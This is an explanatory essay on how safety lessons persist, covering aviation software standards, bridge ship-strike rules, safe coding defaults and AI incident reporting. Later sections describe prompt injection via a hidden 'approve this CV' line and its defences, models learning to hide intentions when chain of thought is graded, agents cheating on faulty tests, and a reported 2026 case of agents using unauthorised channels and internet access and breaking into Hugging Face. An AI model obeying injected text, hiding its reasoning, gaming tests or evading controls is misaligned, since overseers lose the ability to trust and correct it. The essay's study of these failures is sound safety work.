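One way to arrive at one in a billion is to imagine a fleet of 100 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each plane has 10 systems with 10 possible catastrophic failures apiece, that makes 100 possible failures per plane. To expect no more than one catastrophe in the life of the fleet, each type of failure must occur less than once in 10 million × 100, or one billion, hours.

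Tracing is central to the standard, which requires developers to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also be able to trace each piece of code back to a requirement. If somebody deletes a check that a requirement calls for, the gap should show up in the records. A new engineer who wonders why a line exists can look up the requirement behind it, which the team in the earlier example of the deleted fraud check could not do.

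But tracing can't show whether the requirement itself was right. According to Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, essentially all failures of flight software come from bad requirements and none from programming errors. When Rushby was writing, no passenger plane had crashed because of a software error, but there had been several serious incidents. Rushby writes in the slides for *Scientific Certification* that the standard "is about correctness, not safety". The 737 MAX later fitted this argument, since its software largely did what Boeing had specified.

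Rushby's evidence is incomplete because companies don't publish their internal data and outsiders learn about an error only when it causes an incident. The standard could still be catching nearly all programming errors before a plane flies, with the incidents coming from bad requirements. If so, it would be succeeding at what it covers.

It is also hard to know how much of aviation's good record is due to the standard. Rushby separates the chance that software fails into two parts:

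P(failure) ≤ P(the software has a flaw) × P(failure, if it has a flaw)

The standard reduces the chance of a flaw, and extensive testing of the whole aircraft reduces the chance that a flaw causes a failure. Rushby roughly estimates from the incidents that the real failure rate is one in 10 million or worse. If testing accounts for a factor of 1,000, the standard might reduce the chance of a flaw only to about one in 10,000. Some of the record may also be due to the companies' experience and strong safety culture. If so, a company without that experience could adopt the same standard and get worse results.

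### Rules that lose their reasons or fall behind

Even the people who apply a standard may not know what each rule is for. DO-178B requires a thorough kind of testing at level A, called modified condition/decision coverage. Developers must write the tests from the requirements, then measure how many of the code's branches those tests exercise.

The obvious purpose of the rule is to test the code well, but Rushby identifies two others. The rule forces companies to write detailed requirements, because otherwise the tests could not reach most branches. It also exposes code that no requirement calls for, which might do something unexpected in flight. The standard allows alternatives that satisfy the "intent" of a rule, but for most rules it does not record the intent. A regulator who knew only the obvious purpose could therefore approve an automated method that tests the code just as thoroughly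 but does not start from the requirements, and lose the other two protections. Rushby recommends writing down the intent of every rule, and ideally the whole argument for why the rules make a plane safe.

Standards can also fall behind the technology. Aviation's first software standard appeared in 1982, and revisions followed in 1985, 1992 and 2012. Between 1992 and 2012, programmers adopted new languages and methods that the rules barely covered. Rushby thinks this slow pace suits aircraft, whose generations are 10 or 20 years apart, but that standards work less well for novel problems. A standard revised at that pace would be of little use to AI companies, which release major models several times a year.

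### The bridge that the guidance did not cover

In May 1980 a cargo ship struck the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Tampa Bay, Florida, and part of the bridge collapsed. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) describes how the lesson became a rule. The NTSB asked for standards to protect bridge piers. Eleven states and the Federal Highway Administration paid for a research project in 1988, and in 1991 the association of state highway officials, AASHTO, published a guide. According to the NTSB, new bridges on the main highway network have had to limit the risk of collapse from a ship strike since 1994, 14 years after the accident.

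The guide includes a formula for the chance that a ship will bring down a bridge in a given year:

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

N is the number of ships that pass each year, PA the probability that a ship goes off course, PG the probability that such a ship hits a pier, and PC the probability that the bridge then collapses. PF adjusts for barriers or land that might stop the ship first. Engineers do this calculation for each pier and type of ship, then add up the results. The total should not exceed 0.0001 for an essential bridge, or 0.001 for any other bridge.

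In 1991 and again in 2009, AASHTO urged the owners of older bridges to do the same calculation, but nobody could require them to. Federal law lets the Federal Highway Administration require checks on how much traffic an existing bridge can carry, but not on whether it would survive being hit by a ship.

Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge opened in 1977. Its designers protected the piers, although the specifications of the time did not mention ship collisions. In 1980, the same year as the Skyway collapse, a container ship lost its steering and hit one of the piers. The barrier around the pier stopped the ship, the bridge suffered only minor damage, and the owner rebuilt the barrier to its original design.

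On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali, about ten times as heavy as the earlier ship, lost power and hit the same pier. The bridge collapsed and six workers died. The NTSB then did the calculation that the owner had not done. It found that the annual chance of collapse from a ship strike was 0.0029, or about one in 340, almost 30 times the limit.

The owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, was well placed to know about the guidance. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) notes that another Maryland agency had sat on the committee behind the 2009 guide. The authority belonged to a subcommittee for the national design specifications, which refer to that guide. Yet the NTSB concluded that the authority was probably unaware of the risk to its bridge. The lesson seems to have been available to the authority, but nobody seems to have had a duty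 to apply it. This is not a clear override, because nothing in the NTSB's account shows that anyone considered the calculation and rejected it.

The NTSB identified 68 other bridges whose owners had not done the calculation with recent traffic, and asked the owners to do it. By 25 November 2025, the NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses* listed results for 36 of the bridges, 14 of which were over the limit. The replacement for the Sunshine Skyway was under it. Some dangerous bridges may stay that way for years because there isn't enough money to fix them, according to George Washington University's *Badie Discusses Critical Bridge Vulnerabilities and Funding Challenges in Politico* (2026). Better memory would not help with these bridges, because their owners now know about the danger.

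The British government applied its new rules to existing bridges within months. It had the power to restrict traffic on its trunk roads, while American officials could only recommend a calculation. The two outcomes suggest that applying a lesson to existing structures requires someone with the authority to inspect them and money for repairs.

### What exists for AI

AI has several sets of written rules in late 2026, but most require a company to have a process for managing risk and let the company decide the technical content.

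The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and some address specific dangers. Developers must guard against attackers who tamper with training data, and the people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The second requirement reflects the lesson about supervisors that Uber neglected. But the Act mostly names dangers without giving tested remedies.

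European standards bodies are supposed to supply that detail in harmonised standards, and regulators will presume that a company following them complies with the matching parts of the Act. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public comment, that October, was about quality management, which is a process. A month later the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements by more than a year, partly because the standards were not ready.

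The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies that make such models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and is mostly about process. A company must write a safety framework, assess certain risks, decide which are acceptable and document its reasons. The chapter also contains some technical lessons. For example, testers must allow for the possibility that a model will hide its abilities during a test, and companies must encrypt the stored weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

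California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has less technical content. The largest developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it, but the law does not specify which tests to run or which safeguards to use. A company that makes a significant change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which could help later engineers find the company's stated reason for removing a rule.

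The most specific lessons are in AI companies' safety frameworks and the reports they publish about them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each name abilities, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, that would require stronger safeguards. One lesson concerns the theft of model weights. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model. Model weights are very large files, so with this limit a thief would need a long time to copy them and staff would have a better chance of noticing.

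But a company's framework binds only that company, which can change it. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework lets the company relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Florida's builders can't rewrite the building code because a competitor uses cheaper roofs. SB 53 requires companies to make changes to their frameworks public but does not forbid them.

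There is a good argument for rules about process while a field is changing quickly. A detailed list of safeguards from 2023 would have missed many of the problems of today's agents, and a company might have followed it instead of looking for new dangers. But some lessons are settled enough to become specific rules now. An agent should not be able to edit the tests used to grade it, and a company that trains a model on users' approval should test it for sycophancy before release. An outside inspector could check compliance with both rules. If each rule came with its reason and the conditions where it applies, later engineers could tell when to replace it.

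The code's safety chapter and SB 53 apply to companies that develop the most powerful models, so they do not cover most new builders, such as a shop owner who uses such a model to build a booking site. Even a new law for these builders would not repair the sites already online, and there are far too many for inspectors to check. A safety lesson is more likely to reach these builders through the tools they use.

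## Lessons kept in tools and defaults

A safe default is a tool or library whose ordinary use avoids a known error. Its makers have to know the lesson, but it can protect users who don't understand the danger, as a ready-made password function did for one of the Bonn students.

### How Google blocks unsafe queries

Google has used this idea to nearly eliminate some types of flaw from its software. In *Safe Coding*, Kern (2025), a Google security engineer, explains the method and argues that training programmers and looking for bugs afterwards have not worked well enough. Many ordinary operations are safe only under certain conditions, and those conditions may depend on code that someone else wrote in a distant part of the program.

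Suppose a programmer writes a function that finds products matching a condition by pasting that condition into a database query. A colleague working elsewhere later passes the function text that a visitor typed. Neither piece of code looks dangerous alone, but together they allow SQL injection.

Google's engineers start by identifying the risky operation, here sending ordinary text to the database as a command, and deciding what would make it safe. "The query must be trustworthy" is too vague for a machine to check, so they are stricter, requiring that a programmer wrote every part of the query in the source code. Anything a visitor typed must be sent separately, as in a parameterised query.

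They then wrap the risky operation in a safe interface. Ordinary text has no record of where it came from, so Google created a special type of value for queries, called TrustedSqlString. Programmers can build one only from text that is fixed in the source code, and the new query function accepts nothing else. A programmer can therefore add this text to a query:

`"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?"`

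but not this, because the value of `name` comes from outside:

`"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = " + name`

The third step is to make the compiler, which turns source code into working software, reject everything else. Compilers in many languages already check that each value has the right type, so an unsafe query causes an ordinary error and the application does not build. Another automatic check stops programmers from going back to the old query function, and its error message can point them to the safe one. Kern notes that guidance delivered this way "can't be forgotten", unlike a training course.

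Finally, engineers send exceptions to experts. Some code needs the risky operation, if only to build the safe interface itself. A programmer can use the operation only in a module on a central list, and security experts review each module before adding it to the list.

A small team at Google maintains these tools for thousands of developers. The developers can follow the rule without knowing the rationale, so the lesson survives rapid hiring much better. But the experts still need to know the rationale. If they lost it, they could approve a dangerous exception, and few people elsewhere in the company could tell.

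### What Google reports

Google reports in an overview of its security commitments (2024) that it began redesigning its query functions in 2013 and has seen no SQL injection since in the hundreds of applications that use them. It took the same approach to cross-site scripting, building web frameworks that automatically neutralise text entered by visitors. Together, hundreds of complex applications on these frameworks now produce less than one report of cross-site scripting a year. Google also added protections to its older core products, where such flaws fell by 90% over a decade.

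Google is reporting on itself, and unreported flaws may still exist. But the company pays outsiders who find flaws in its products, so many people have a reason to look. A decade without an SQL injection would be hard to explain if the method did not work.

### Safer languages in Android

Google's phone operating system, Android, provides a second test. Much of it is written in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can make a program use memory it shouldn't, such as the space beyond the end of a list. Attackers can exploit these memory-safety flaws to take over a device. Rust is a newer language for the same kind of work, and its compiler rejects most code that could contain such a flaw. Programmers can still write risky code in Rust, but only in a block marked "unsafe".

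Around 2019, the Android team began moving new code to Rust and other memory-safe languages. According to Google, memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. Google says that the number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the drop in their share wasn't only due to other flaws becoming more common.

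The improvement is surprising because most of Android's code was still in the unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code. If people find and fix flaws at a steady rate, the share that remains after t years is

e^(−t/L)

where L is the average lifetime of a flaw. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, which Google used in a simulation based on projects like Android, five-year-old code has about 14% as many flaws per line as new code. Longer lifetimes from a study of open-source software give about 29%. A team can therefore prevent most future flaws by changing how it writes new code, without rewriting everything it already has.

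This calculation may make old code look safer than it is. It relies on how quickly people found flaws in the past, and AI tools are now finding some that had remained for years, such as the PHP2Shell flaws.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw in roughly five million lines. The team fixed it before release, and another Android protection would have stopped attackers from exploiting it. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if another 50 turned up, the rate would be about 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

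The switch to Rust also affects incentives. Android's engineers spend about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than changes in C++, and they reverse medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Upwind argued that companies neglect security because it slows them down. A team that already knows Rust has less reason to override the lesson, because the safer language is also quicker to work in.

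### Outside evidence

Researchers outside Google have found similar effects. In *Grading on a Curve*, Tracey and Goldberg (2023) studied parts of the Firefox web browser that Mozilla had replaced with Rust versions. They looked for commits that had introduced a security flaw, and estimated how the risk of introducing one changed with a programmer's number of previous commits.

Tracey and Goldberg estimated the risk for a programmer's first commit at 4% in C++ and 0.06% in Rust, or about 70 times higher in C++. By the hundredth commit, their formulas give about 0.8% in C++ and 0.1% in Rust. Rust programmers were relatively safe from the start, without the experience that made C++ programmers much safer. Tracey and Goldberg suggest that the slight rise in Rust came from experienced people taking on the hardest parts of the code.

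The factor of 70 depends on a curve fitted to few flaws. In the raw counts, 49 of 10,740 C++ commits and 14 of 15,455 Rust commits were flawed, so a Rust commit was about a fifth as likely to have a flaw. Still, the study suggests that a tool can replace some of the experience that newcomers lack. New contributors arrived faster after the switch to Rust, which doesn't fit well with the alternative explanation that Rust attracted only a small group of skilled programmers.

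A flaw that Mozilla had fixed in the C++ code also returned with the Rust rewrite, because of the way Firefox was set up. A rewrite can lose any lesson that the new language does not enforce.

Whether a protection is on by default also matters. *Impact of Frameworks on Security of JavaScript Applications* (Peguero, 2021) compared open-source web projects built with different tools. It checked 170 projects for cross-site scripting and 364 for protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to a site where the visitor is logged in.

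| Danger | Tool | Protection | Projects that avoided the danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-site scripting | Jade/Pug | Programmer adds it | 62% |
| Cross-site scripting | EJS | Programmer adds it | 57% |
| Cross-site scripting | AngularJS | Built in and on | 88% |
| Request forgery | Express | Programmer adds a plug-in | 14% |
| Request forgery | Koa | Programmer adds a plug-in | 19% |
| Request forgery | Hapi | Programmer adds a plug-in | 35% |
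| Request forgery | Sails | Built in but off | 14% |

Sails included the protection, but only 7 of its 107 projects had turned it on. Another 8 were safe because they tracked logins in a way the attack can't exploit. Hapi's better result was entirely due to projects that tracked logins this way. Built-in protection that programmers have to switch on seems little more useful than protection they have to install, probably because both require them to know about the danger.

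Different tools may attract different programmers, which could explain some of these gaps. Finifter and Wagner reduced this problem in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* by examining nine versions of the same application, each written by a professional team in 30 hours. Automatic protections appeared to work well, while those programmers had to apply each time gave little benefit. Nine teams are too few to be conclusive, and each team chose its own framework, but the result agrees with Peguero's.

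Bad defaults spread too. Web applications often use a secret key to protect logins and password resets. When a programmer starts a project in Django, the framework generates a key and writes it into the code, where anyone can read it if the programmer publishes the project. Flask, a simpler framework, leaves the key to the programmer. Bozzolan, Calzavara and colleagues found in *Behind the Curtain* that 41% of Django applications and 20% of Flask ones had keys fixed in their code. Django has many built-in protections, but this convenience seems to have led programmers into an error that fewer Flask programmers made.

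### Where the method stops working

Most of Google's large services share one collection of code and one build system, so a central team can replace a risky function, block the old one and update the programs that used it. Few companies could do all of this, but small ones can still benefit by choosing a language or framework with good defaults. Kern adds that in a small code collection, a simple text search before each change can catch forbidden functions.

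Old code remains a problem. Vander Stoep expects C and C++ to persist, and Google still needs other protections for code written in them. A company that cannot afford to update its old programs will keep their flaws even if all its new code is safe.

The method also assumes that programmers mean well. Kern describes how a determined programmer could copy a visitor's text into a TrustedSqlString one character at a time, by looking up each character in a list of approved ones. The compiler would accept this. Kern says this is not a significant problem at Google, because trusted developers are very unlikely to write something so obviously wrong. Coding agents may be less reliable, since an agent under pressure to make code compile might defeat a safety check, much as Vaid's agents cheated on faulty tests.

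Some lessons are also too hard for a machine to check. Many vibe-coded applications, for example, get access control wrong. A tool can require every page to check the user's identity, but it can't determine which customers should see which invoices, so a person has to decide that and write the rule correctly.

Even a good automatic check needs a sensible response when it fails. Kern notes that stopping the program is fine for some applications but can be unacceptable in critical ones. Ariane 5's guidance computers, for example, shut down in flight.

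### Why a prompt can't work like a query

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the kind of safe interface that solved SQL injection would not solve prompt injection, even though the two attacks are similar.

A parameterised query works because a database handles instructions and data differently. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions and the outside material as one text, and predicts what should come next. If a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden the words "approve this CV" in it, nothing inside the model guarantees that it will treat those words only as something to assess.

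Marking outside material or training a model to prioritise the developer's instructions makes prompt injection less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. Blocking suspicious phrases is even less effective, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C thinks developers may never solve prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries solve SQL injection, and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk would be intolerable.

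This argument applies to the model but not to the software around it. David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgement. One, which came from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person has. An assistant that reads a stranger's email would temporarily lose access to the user's files and payments. A hidden instruction in the email could still distort the summary, but it could not make the assistant send money.

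An agent framework could enforce this rule by default. Like TrustedSqlString, it would track where text came from, and it would refuse to make a payment after the model had read anything from outside. The developer would not need to know about prompt injection. But some users want an assistant that reads invoices and pays them, and the rule would block that feature along with the danger. A safer version might ask the user to approve each payment, but this brings back the problem of supervisors who stop checking what they approve.

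### Automatic checks in AI training

AI companies have begun to build one of their own lessons into their training software. The lesson is to keep a reasoning model's chain of thought, the thinking it writes out before it answers, away from the systems that grade its work. Developers can read the chain of thought for signs of cheating. But if they also score it during training, the model may learn to hide its intentions, as happened when researchers penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat.

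OpenAI had a policy to this effect, but in 2026 it discovered that its graders had seen the chain of thought in parts of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found the mistake by building an automatic detector and running it on past training. Anthropic had made the same error. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that graders could see the chain of thought in 8% of training episodes for three of Anthropic's models.

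OpenAI found no clear sign that the mistake had made its models' reasoning less informative, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The episode is still good evidence that a written policy achieves little by itself. OpenAI's own researchers had helped establish the lesson, and the policy was in force, yet the error affected several models before anyone noticed. It was an accident, so nobody seems to have overridden the rule. OpenAI (2026) concluded in May that prevention "has to be built into the process" and said it was improving its real-time detection and internal checks.

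A detector that scans finished training runs finds the error only after the model has learned from it. Google's method would prevent the error. The training software could give graders a type of transcript that never includes the chain of thought, and block any run that used another type from starting without an expert's approval. This lesson seems to suit such a check because software can easily detect whether a grader receives the reasoning. The check would miss cases where a model repeated its reasoning in its final answer, so developers would still need to test the result.

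Shared tests can do part of that job. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes 13 evaluations, set in 24 environments, that measure how much a model's reasoning reveals about its behaviour. If a company runs them on every new model, it can notice a decline even if nobody there remembers why one would matter. But managers can ignore a test result more easily than a check that stops the training run.

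For people who build software by prompting, the most useful place for a safe default is probably the service they use. A vibe coding company can choose the framework, database library and checks for all its customers, which gives it some of the central control that Google has over its own code. It could refuse to publish a booking site whose customer list has no access rules, and have the agent fix the problem without involving the shop owner. It could also add security instructions to every request, as Deng's team did with some success, but these are weaker than a compiler's checks because an agent can fail to follow them. A service that chose a bad default, as Django did with its keys, could also copy the flaw into millions of projects.

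## Lessons kept in investigations and incident databases

Somebody has to notice a failure and work out why it happened before anyone can write a rule or build a safe default. Aviation has permanent organisations to do this work. For AI, the public record of failures comes mostly from journalists and from what companies choose to publish.

### From a near miss to a changed manual

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountain. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the earlier crew's airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn the rest of the industry.

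The FAA responded by funding a confidential reporting system, which opened in April 1976. It asked NASA to run the system because NASA neither investigates accidents nor punishes pilots. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report things that nearly went wrong, and an analyst removes anything that could identify the sender. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly.

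NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. When reports describe a danger that needs fixing, its staff alert an organisation with the authority to act. In February 2026 they received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts, or about one for every 250. They also publish some of the reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

The NTSB examines accidents in much more depth. It cannot make rules, so it addresses each recommendation to a named organisation and tracks the response until it closes the case, usually several years later. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* describes a seaplane crash near Mutiny Bay in Washington State in September 2022, which killed all ten people on board. Investigators found that the mechanism that adjusts the tail had unscrewed in flight because its lock ring was missing. After an NTSB recommendation, the manufacturer changed its maintenance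 manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics take the part apart, so even those who have never heard of the crash will fit one. The NTSB accepted this change in April 2026.

### What the recommendations achieve

Most organisations do what the NTSB asks. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008. The rate never changes by more than half a percentage point between consecutive years, so these are probably running totals, which would hide a bad year. In 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, but the hardest recommendations can stay open for a long time.

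The FAA's record looks worse. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations the FAA had received since 2000 were either closed with a response the NTSB called unacceptable or replaced by a newer recommendation. Of the 187 still open, about a third had so far received an unacceptable response. One, from 2016, is to put flight data recorders and monitoring on charter and other for-hire flights. At least 19 people have since died in accidents that led the NTSB to repeat its concerns, though recorders would not necessarily have saved them.

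The FAA often refuses NTSB recommendations because of cost. It has to show that the benefits of a major rule justify the expense, but the NTSB does not have to show this when it makes a recommendation. These refusals are therefore disagreements or overrides, and they are easy to identify in the tracking system because the FAA has to give its reasons in writing.

It is harder to show that the system prevents accidents. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, reports that airline deaths per passenger mile have fallen by a factor of 81 since 1970 and credits shared accident records with much of the decline. But aircraft, navigation and training all improved over the same period. NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*,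 notes that researchers have rarely examined the recommendations since a former NTSB official reviewed roughly the first 25 years of them.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) provides the most direct evidence. Using data from 1990 to 2007, it found that airlines became safer after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. Airlines also learned from near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not from those without a clear warning of serious harm. The finding about an airline's own accidents may partly reflect the statistical problem that affected the rocket launch study, since the method again compares each company with its own average. That problem less easily explains why airlines learned from only one kind of near miss.

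Structural engineers in Britain copied the aviation model. After box girder failures and the partial collapse of Ronan Point, a London tower block, they set up a standing committee on structural safety in 1976. This led in 2005 to CROSS, a confidential scheme in which experts comment on anonymised reports and publish them. A law passed after the Grenfell Tower fire requires an official voluntary reporting system independent of the building regulator, and CROSS will run it until at least 2028, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *CROSS UK named as the official voluntary occurrence reporting system*.

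CROSS is tiny by comparison. International Fire and Safety Journal's *CROSS UK marks 20 years of confidential safety reporting* counts a little over 1,000 reports and alerts in two decades, about what NASA receives in three days. CROSS also has less power to get a reply. It issued an alert in 2019 about RAAC, a lightweight concrete found in many school roofs, but the government told more than 100 English schools to close the affected areas only in 2023.

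### NASA's neglected database

NASA also keeps a database for its own engineers, the Lessons Learned Information System. GAO's *NASA* (2002), an audit for Congress, found that managers had to review the database regularly and that only 23% of those surveyed had ever entered a lesson. Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002) lists their reasons: the database was hard to sift through and did not give them useful lessons, they were too busy to contribute, and people were reluctant to discuss past mistakes.

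Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General surveyed 28 projects. Of their managers, 57% used the database at all and 43% contributed to it, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG*. The managers thought it was outdated, awkward to use and had little that was relevant to their work. The inspector general concluded that the database was "of diminishing and questionable value", partly because NASA had come to favour other ways of sharing knowledge. Some lessons may therefore have reached engineers in those ways.

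NASA therefore ran both a reporting system that pilots valued and a database that its own managers neglected. Pilots gain legal protection by reporting, and someone reads every report and passes on the urgent ones. NASA managers gained nothing by admitting a mistake, and those who needed a lesson had to think to search for it, which is hard for someone who does not know the danger exists. Nobody was waiting for a reply, so nothing happened if no one searched.

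NASA's two shuttle disasters show that even a formal recommendation can lose its effect over time. Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas leaked past the rubber seals in a booster. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and managers had come to regard the damage as acceptable. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because foam from the fuel tank had punctured its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance issue.

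The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the organisational causes of the Challenger loss had returned after 17 years. Schedules again put pressure on decisions, safety staff spoke up too little, and managers worried too little when equipment behaved in ways its designers had not intended.

NASA had kept the technical lesson, since the redesigned booster joint never caused another accident. It had also created a new safety office in response to the Challenger inquiry's call for an independent safety organisation. But the Board found that safety work across the agency still depended on funding from the programmes it was supposed to check. Unlike a redesigned joint, a change in how managers behave can fade after an investigation closes, so somebody probably needs to check it again years after the recommendation has officially been carried out.

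### AI's incident databases

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, followed aviation's example. It is a searchable collection of published articles about harm or near harm involving AI. Volunteers submit the articles, and editors group them by incident. Incident 3, for example, is the 737 MAX crashes. The database began with about 1,000 articles, and by March 2025 it had 4,743, covering 962 incidents.

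McGregor, who started the database, wanted product managers, risk officers and engineers to search it before launching a product. Someone adding automatic translation to a social network, for example, could learn that software had once translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to the user's arrest. McGregor argued that once people list and share such outcomes, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms." But this is true only of companies that search the database, and NASA could not get its own managers to look up past lessons even by requiring it.

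The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second collection called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It uses software to find and classify news stories, so it can cover far more than volunteers can, but it is still limited to what the press reports.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents and found that this is a serious limit. Journalists can usually find out who was harmed and which company was involved, but they seldom see the code, the training data or the test results. Their articles therefore rarely explain a failure well enough for another developer to avoid it.

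The Uber crash in Arizona was an exception. A researcher was able to identify 24 sources of risk in it, from technical faults to the company's culture, because transport accidents bring in official investigators, who can demand documents and publish what they find.

The database's editors tried to fill the gap by asking companies for their own accounts, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since then have any response. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 articles that editors had tagged as responses and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition. That left about five official statements, including Microsoft's post about Tay. In these statements the companies promised to learn but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

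Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and operated the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 that had a response. With so few responses, this gap could be partly chance. The collection is also a poor guide to how often AI fails, because it consists almost entirely of articles in English and a handful of people submitted many of them.

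There is little evidence that developers use the database. Before it opened, McGregor reported interest from accounting firms, consultancies, law firms and academics. Researchers have since used it to classify software bugs and threats, and at least one university course has used it. But nobody seems to have published a survey of how many AI companies check it before launching a product. NASA's auditors found out by asking managers, and it would be easy to ask product teams at AI companies the same question.

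### Laws that require a report

Governments have begun to require reports from the companies themselves, which know much more about a failure than a journalist does.

| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
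| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | The state | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

Article 55 also requires companies to report possible corrective measures and to keep the model and the computers it runs on secure. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* discusses this security duty in light of the events of July 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds firmer deadlines for a first report, from two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Under a separate article of the Act, makers of high-risk systems report to national authorities.

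SB 53 covers few near misses. A similar rule in aviation would not have required a report from the crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974. The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and three of them require death, injury or the kind of catastrophe the law was written to prevent. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

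Other engineers may not learn much from these reports either. California will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027, but the individual reports are exempt from its public records law. The exemption protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid. NASA's system is confidential too, but its staff remove the names and publish the details another pilot would need. None of the three laws creates an investigator like the NTSB, whose job is to find the cause and follow up each recommendation.

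On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. Sharing alerts could help with the problem the TWA crash exposed, since a warning would go beyond the company where the incident happened. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the call has no deadlines, and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

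### The inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face

A near miss also preceded the July 2026 break-in. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and using internet access it should not have had. When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the channel or understand why it mattered. They fixed the immediate security problems and let the tests resume, and within days agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

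The interval was about six weeks, as before the TWA crash, but this time the warning did not reach the right people even within one company. The case also fits what Madsen and colleagues found about airlines, because an agent leaving notes for other agents does not look like an emergency.

OpenAI then invited outside investigators, which AI companies seldom do. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at its offices for a total of six days. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

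A month earlier, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR thought investigators would need, only some of which the inquiry provided.

| Access METR called for | Access in this inquiry |
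| --- | --- |
| Run every model involved | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for earlier signs | Outside the agreed scope |

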